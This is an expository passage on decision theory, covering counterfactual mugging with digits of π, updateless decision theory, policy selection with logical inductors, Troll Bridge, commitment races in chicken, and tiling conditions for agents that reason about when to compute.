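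When there are many possible numbers, the best program depends on how likely the agent is to face each problem, so the designer needs those probabilities. If half the numbers are prime, the best program uses the tests, but if very few are, it takes the $60 without testing. An agent that meets a single unfamiliar number, with no designer and no record of similar cases, has to judge for itself what kind of problem it faces and how long to spend judging.

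## Committing before computing when others respond

Besides taking time and money, computing can also hurt an agent when others predict or react to what it works out. Suppose the owner of the box in the primality bet can tell whether the agent is going to test n, and cuts the certain payment from $60 to $10 if it is. Even a free test is then a mistake, because the agent gets an average of 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $10 = $55 instead of the $60 it could have had without testing.

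Good's theorem assumes that computing leaves each act's payoff unchanged, so it does not cover this case. An agent can lose far more when others respond to what it would have done after a different result.

### A predictor and a digit of π

Vladimir Nesov described such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and perfectly accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The game happens once, and the agent learns of it only after the coin has landed tails.

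Later that year, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. The predictor asks for $100 if the digit is even, and would have paid $10,000 if it were odd. An agent that has not worked out the digit and has a credence of 1/2 in each parity will value a policy of paying at

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing at $0. Paying remains the better policy as long as the agent's credence that the digit is odd is above 1/101.

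The digit is 8. An agent that works this out and then chooses the best act by its new credences will refuse to pay, because paying now looks like a pure loss. But the predictor can foresee this, so such an agent would also get nothing if the digit were odd. Being able to compute the digit for free has reduced the value of the game from $4,950 to $0.

The formula for the value of a computation goes wrong here because it finds the best act after each result separately, but what the agent receives if the digit is odd depends on what it would do if the digit were even.

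One can object that the agent loses $100 in the actual world and never sees the $10,000. Nesov points out that an agent that knew about the game in advance would gladly sign a contract to lose $1,000 if it refused to pay. An agent that pays without a contract gets the same benefit. An online entry also called *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a variant in which the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that pays gains $9,900 either way, and one that refuses gets nothing. Ignoring what one would have done on the other side therefore loses money in this variant, though this does not settle the original case.

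The best policy also depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet. A commenter on Nesov's first post imagined a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay. If the agent will meet either the original predictor or the rival, paying is better only if the chance of meeting the rival is below about 33%.

### What would the agent have done?

When the game uses a coin, the predictor can run the agent's program with the input "tails" and see what it does. Prediction is harder if the game instead uses the 10,001st digit, which is a 5. The predictor then has to work out what the agent would do after calculating that this digit is even, but no correct calculation gives that result.

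Nesov's predictor finds the part of the agent's program that calculates whether the digit is even, replaces it with the answer "yes", and runs the altered program. A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if 1 were even, so the result depends on how the predictor edits the program. Nesov replied that the parity of a remote digit enters the program in one place, while the parity of 1 affects nearly everything the agent knows. On this view, the edit gets gradually harder as the fact becomes more central.

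The predictor could also tell the agent that the digit is even and watch what it does, but an agent that checked would discover the lie. Commenters on a 2012 post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, discussed having the predictor compare proof lengths. If the digit is odd, then "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" are both provable, because anything follows from a falsehood. The predictor would use whichever statement has the shorter proof. This gives a sensible answer when the digit is much harder to work out than the agent's behaviour, but one commenter asked why an agent should lose money because a digit happens to have a short proof.

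### A game of chicken

Computing can be harmful in more familiar situations too. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight gets $80 if the other swerves, and nothing if they crash. A driver who swerves gets $20 if the other goes straight, and $50 if both swerve.

Suppose that both drivers are programs that can read each other's code. Each can commit to going straight without looking, or it can first compute the other's move and then choose the best reply. If both try to compute, assume that neither finishes and both swerve. One driver's payoffs are then:

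| | Rival commits | Rival computes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent commits** | $0 | $80 |
| **Agent computes** | $20 | $50 |

A driver that computes lets its rival determine its action, because a committed rival can count on it to swerve. If the agent's credence that the rival will commit is q, committing is worth $80 × (1 − q) and computing is worth $20 × q + $50 × (1 − q), so committing is better whenever q is below 0.6. At q = 1/2, committing is worth $40 and computing is worth $35. But if both drivers start with a credence of 1/2 and reason this way, both commit and crash.

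### Choosing a policy before computing

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009 for problems like the counterfactual mugging. When the agent sees an observation o, it takes the action a that maximizes

E(u | my response to o is a),

where u is its utility and E is the expected value under the beliefs it held before it saw o. In the mugging, those beliefs still give the coin an even chance of landing heads, so the agent pays.

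*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a game in which this version can fail. An agent chooses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that it will choose red the other time, red looks better both times, and it ends up with $5. Dai's 2010 revision fixes this by choosing the whole policy at once.

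Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that an agent that chooses a policy can always choose the policy of acting on its latest information. An agent that always acts on its latest information cannot commit to any other policy, so choosing a policy is never worse, judged by the agent's earlier beliefs. Choosing a policy also makes some computing safe again. In the mugging, an agent that has already decided to pay can compute the digit without losing anything. An agent still should not run the test if the owner of the box cuts the certain payment whenever the test is used, whatever its result.

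Dai's theory takes the earlier beliefs as given. In the standard model, an agent never assigned a credence of 1/2 to the digit being odd, so it has no suitable earlier beliefs to use. An updateless agent therefore needs some way to represent logical uncertainty before it can choose a policy for the digit.

### Using an early logical inductor

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) takes the earlier beliefs from logical induction, which represents credences as market prices. The agent runs an inductor briefly and uses the early prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for longer, and the policy determines how it uses the later prices. In the primality bet, a good policy would be to take the box if the later price of "n is prime" is above 60 cents. In the mugging, a good policy would be to pay if asked, whatever the later price of "the digit is odd". The agent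 also occasionally tries other policies, at moments it cannot predict from the early prices, so that it does not keep a false belief about a policy it would otherwise never use.

The method also helps against a predictor with less computing power than the agent. Suppose one box contains $1,000, and a second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the second box. The agent can simulate the predictor to find out what is in the second box. It will then take both boxes, since that is always worth $1,000 more. The predictor cannot follow the agent's whole computation, but it can learn from past cases that such agents take both boxes, and so leave the second one empty. If the agent chooses its policy early enough that the predictor can follow the choice, it can commit to taking only the second box and get the $1,000,000.

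This depends on when the early stage ends. Suppose the agent can run its inductor for 1,000 days, the prices relevant to the mugging become sensible around day 50, and the market works out the digit on day 200. If the agent chooses its policy on day 10, it will rely on prices that could be almost anything. If it chooses on day 300, it will know that the digit is even and decide to refuse. It should choose after day 50 and before day 200. If the digit is so easy that the market works it out on day 30, there is no good time to choose a policy, because the digit is known before the relevant prices become sensible.

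The agent cannot calculate the right day in advance, because no computable rule determines in general when an inductor's prices become reliable. Demski notes that a shorter early stage covers easier digits but makes the agent slower to settle on reasonable policies. The method, which Demski calls "a dirty trick", does not specify how long the stage should be. A commenter suggested using a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early one, but the agent would then have to decide when to end that earlier stage.

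One problem, Troll Bridge, defeats the method whenever the early stage ends. The agent can cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up exactly when the agent crosses as one of its experiments. Demski gives a sketch of a proof that the agent will learn never to cross except as an experiment:

1. Suppose the agent had a proof that crossing leads to an explosion.
2. If it crossed anyway, it would have to be as an experiment, because an agent with nearly consistent beliefs would not otherwise choose something it had proved to be bad. The troll would then blow up the bridge.
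3. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove that if crossing provably leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to an explosion.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it can then prove outright that crossing leads to an explosion.

Ending the early stage sooner only delays the point at which the agent finds this proof.

### Commitment races

In the game of chicken, a driver gains by committing before the other does. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) generalizes this to any agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Such agents threaten others they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to.

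"Before" here refers to how much an agent has worked out when it commits, not to clock time. An agent can discover a rival's commitment just by thinking about the rival, even if the rival will not act until next year. This gives the agent a reason to commit while it still knows very little, and it may commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. They use different formulas for a fair division of gains, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

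Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents who see this coming face a conflict, because they would all benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each benefits individually from committing sooner. The game of chicken above shows the same conflict. If both drivers compute, each gets $50. But if they choose at random, with odds such that neither can gain by changing strategy, each commits 60% of the time and gets only $32 on average. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have been unable to commit to anything at the time.

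Being updateless does not solve the problem. Two updateless drivers who each expect the other to swerve will both commit and crash, although each has followed the best policy by its own earlier beliefs. A driver could instead adopt a policy that depends on what the other does, but then the other can exploit it. Learning everything first and then deciding which information to use does not solve the problem either. A rival can still influence that decision if it depends on the information, and otherwise the agent is back to choosing from its early beliefs.

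An updateless agent has no need to avoid information, since it responds to each fact as its earlier beliefs recommend. But it still has to judge from those beliefs which facts it can safely respond to, and agents with different early beliefs may make incompatible judgements.

*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists both commitment races and logical updatelessness among the open problems. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI could avoid the race by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster.

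### Agents that keep their way of choosing

An agent willing to give something up to bind itself in advance has a reason to change how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues look for conditions under which an agent has no such reason. They call a set of properties "tiling" if an agent with them is not motivated to change them over time.

Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes a fair world, meaning that a policy's payoff depends only on the behaviour it produces. Any policy that uses self-modification then has an equally good alternative that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a real agent cannot settle every future response in one calculation, so it needs to trust decisions it cannot yet predict.

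Another theorem, which needs stronger assumptions, covers an agent that chooses one response at a time and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. For example, each self-modification can change only one response, and the agent must not expect its separate choices to work against each other, as they do in the game with the buttons. The agent must also value its unknown later choice at least as highly as the best choice available now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent deciding how long to compute rarely knows this.

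The theorems do not cover agents with logical uncertainty. Demski and colleagues call the early beliefs of such an agent "terrible", and want it to rely on later information whenever that does no harm. They illustrate this with a mugging in which the predictor asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If it sees ten heads in a row, its credence that the next toss will be heads rises to 11/12.

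- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those same ten heads, paying is worth 1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10, or about −$0.83. The agent should refuse.
- If the predictor bases the chance of a $100 payment on how likely the agent was to pay over all the practice results it might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it saw.

The agent should therefore use the evidence in its decision if the predictor takes the same evidence into account. Demski and colleagues generalize this to say that an agent can safely act on a result if its choice after that result has a negligible effect on how likely the other results are and on how well the agent does after them.

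For logical facts, it is unclear what the "results" are, because an agent's beliefs can change as it thinks, without any new observation. One could treat the agent's complete list of prices as the observation, but a sentence stating them all is too long for the early market to have priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a version of logical induction that extends the prices to such sentences, so that each day's price changes count as conditioning. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, with some further constraints, would lead to a tiling theorem. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto produced a version of updateless decision theory that Demski and colleagues describe as "not a very good one".

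### Giving weight to refuted claims

Once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, it has a reason to pay only if it still gives some weight to the digit being odd. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that consistency requires this. Suppose an AI that cannot compute the digit must write a program that can, and the program will face the logical mugging. Making the program pay is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI should accept, so it should write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. An AI that wants its later self to behave like this program needs a permanent set of weights for mathematical claims. The post acknowledges that this is strange, because the AI might have to make sacrifices for worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5.

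The agent also needs a view about what would follow if the refuted claim were true, and only some models of logical uncertainty can provide one.

With impossible worlds, the agent can easily keep a weight of 1/2 on a world that lists "the digit is odd" when it chooses policies, and use updated weights for everything else. But the model does not determine what else is true in that world. The modeller has to add that the predictor pays $10,000, and could equally have added that it pays nothing. Including everything that follows from the world's list would not settle which it pays, because "the digit is odd" contradicts the rules of arithmetic, and together they imply both.

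Awareness models in which arithmetic holds in every world cannot represent an agent's beliefs before it computes the digit, because they assign "the digit is odd" a credence of 0 from the start.

An early inductor state does better, because its prices can link the digit to the payment without a modeller having to specify the link. While the price of "the digit is odd" is near 50 cents, the agent can divide the price of "the digit is odd and the predictor pays" by it to get a usable estimate of the probability of payment if the digit is odd. After the market has worked out the digit, this becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers, so the agent has to keep a copy of the early prices. Demski concludes that there is no single correct answer to what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only a series of answers from stages with different amounts of computing, some more useful than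 others.

A commenter on Nesov's second post suggested a way for the agent to pay without giving weight to possibilities it has refuted. If the predictor runs an altered copy of the agent's program, an agent that calculates "even" cannot tell whether it is the original or the copy, so it has not ruled out that the digit is odd. It can pay because of this ordinary uncertainty. This works only against predictors that use such copies.

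### Should an agent update on logical facts?

One proposal is that an agent should be updateless about what it observes but always update on what it calculates. It would then pay in the coin version of the mugging and refuse in the digit version. It never has to avoid thinking to protect its earlier beliefs, and it doesn't rely forever on credences it formed before it had done much thinking. It loses money in logical muggings, but these may be rare, and it can commit in advance if it expects one.

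Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case that makes it harder to defend acting on any fixed set of early beliefs. The predictor comes back every week and asks for money again because of the same coin toss. The early beliefs still give heads and tails equal chances, so the agent pays every time. At $100 a week, this costs it $5,200 a year. If a digit of π replaced the coin toss, the agent would go on paying because of a claim it had refuted years earlier.

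The first argument against updating is that calculation is hard to separate from observation. An agent can work out the digit itself or read it off a calculator's screen. It learns the same thing either way, but under the proposal it would refuse to pay in the first case and pay in the second. Committing in advance is only a partial remedy, because the agent has to choose its commitment before it has thought much. Logical muggings may also be more common than they seem, since bargaining can have the same structure. In chicken, the rival's move follows from its program, so an agent that always acts on what it calculates will swerve for any rival that commits first.

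An agent could compromise by applying Demski and colleagues' condition to each computation. In the original primality bet, what the agent does if n is prime has no effect on what it gets if n is composite, so it can test n and act on the result. The condition fails in the mugging and can fail in chicken. But to check the condition, the agent has to work out how others would respond to its choices, and in chicken that may reveal the move it was better off not computing.
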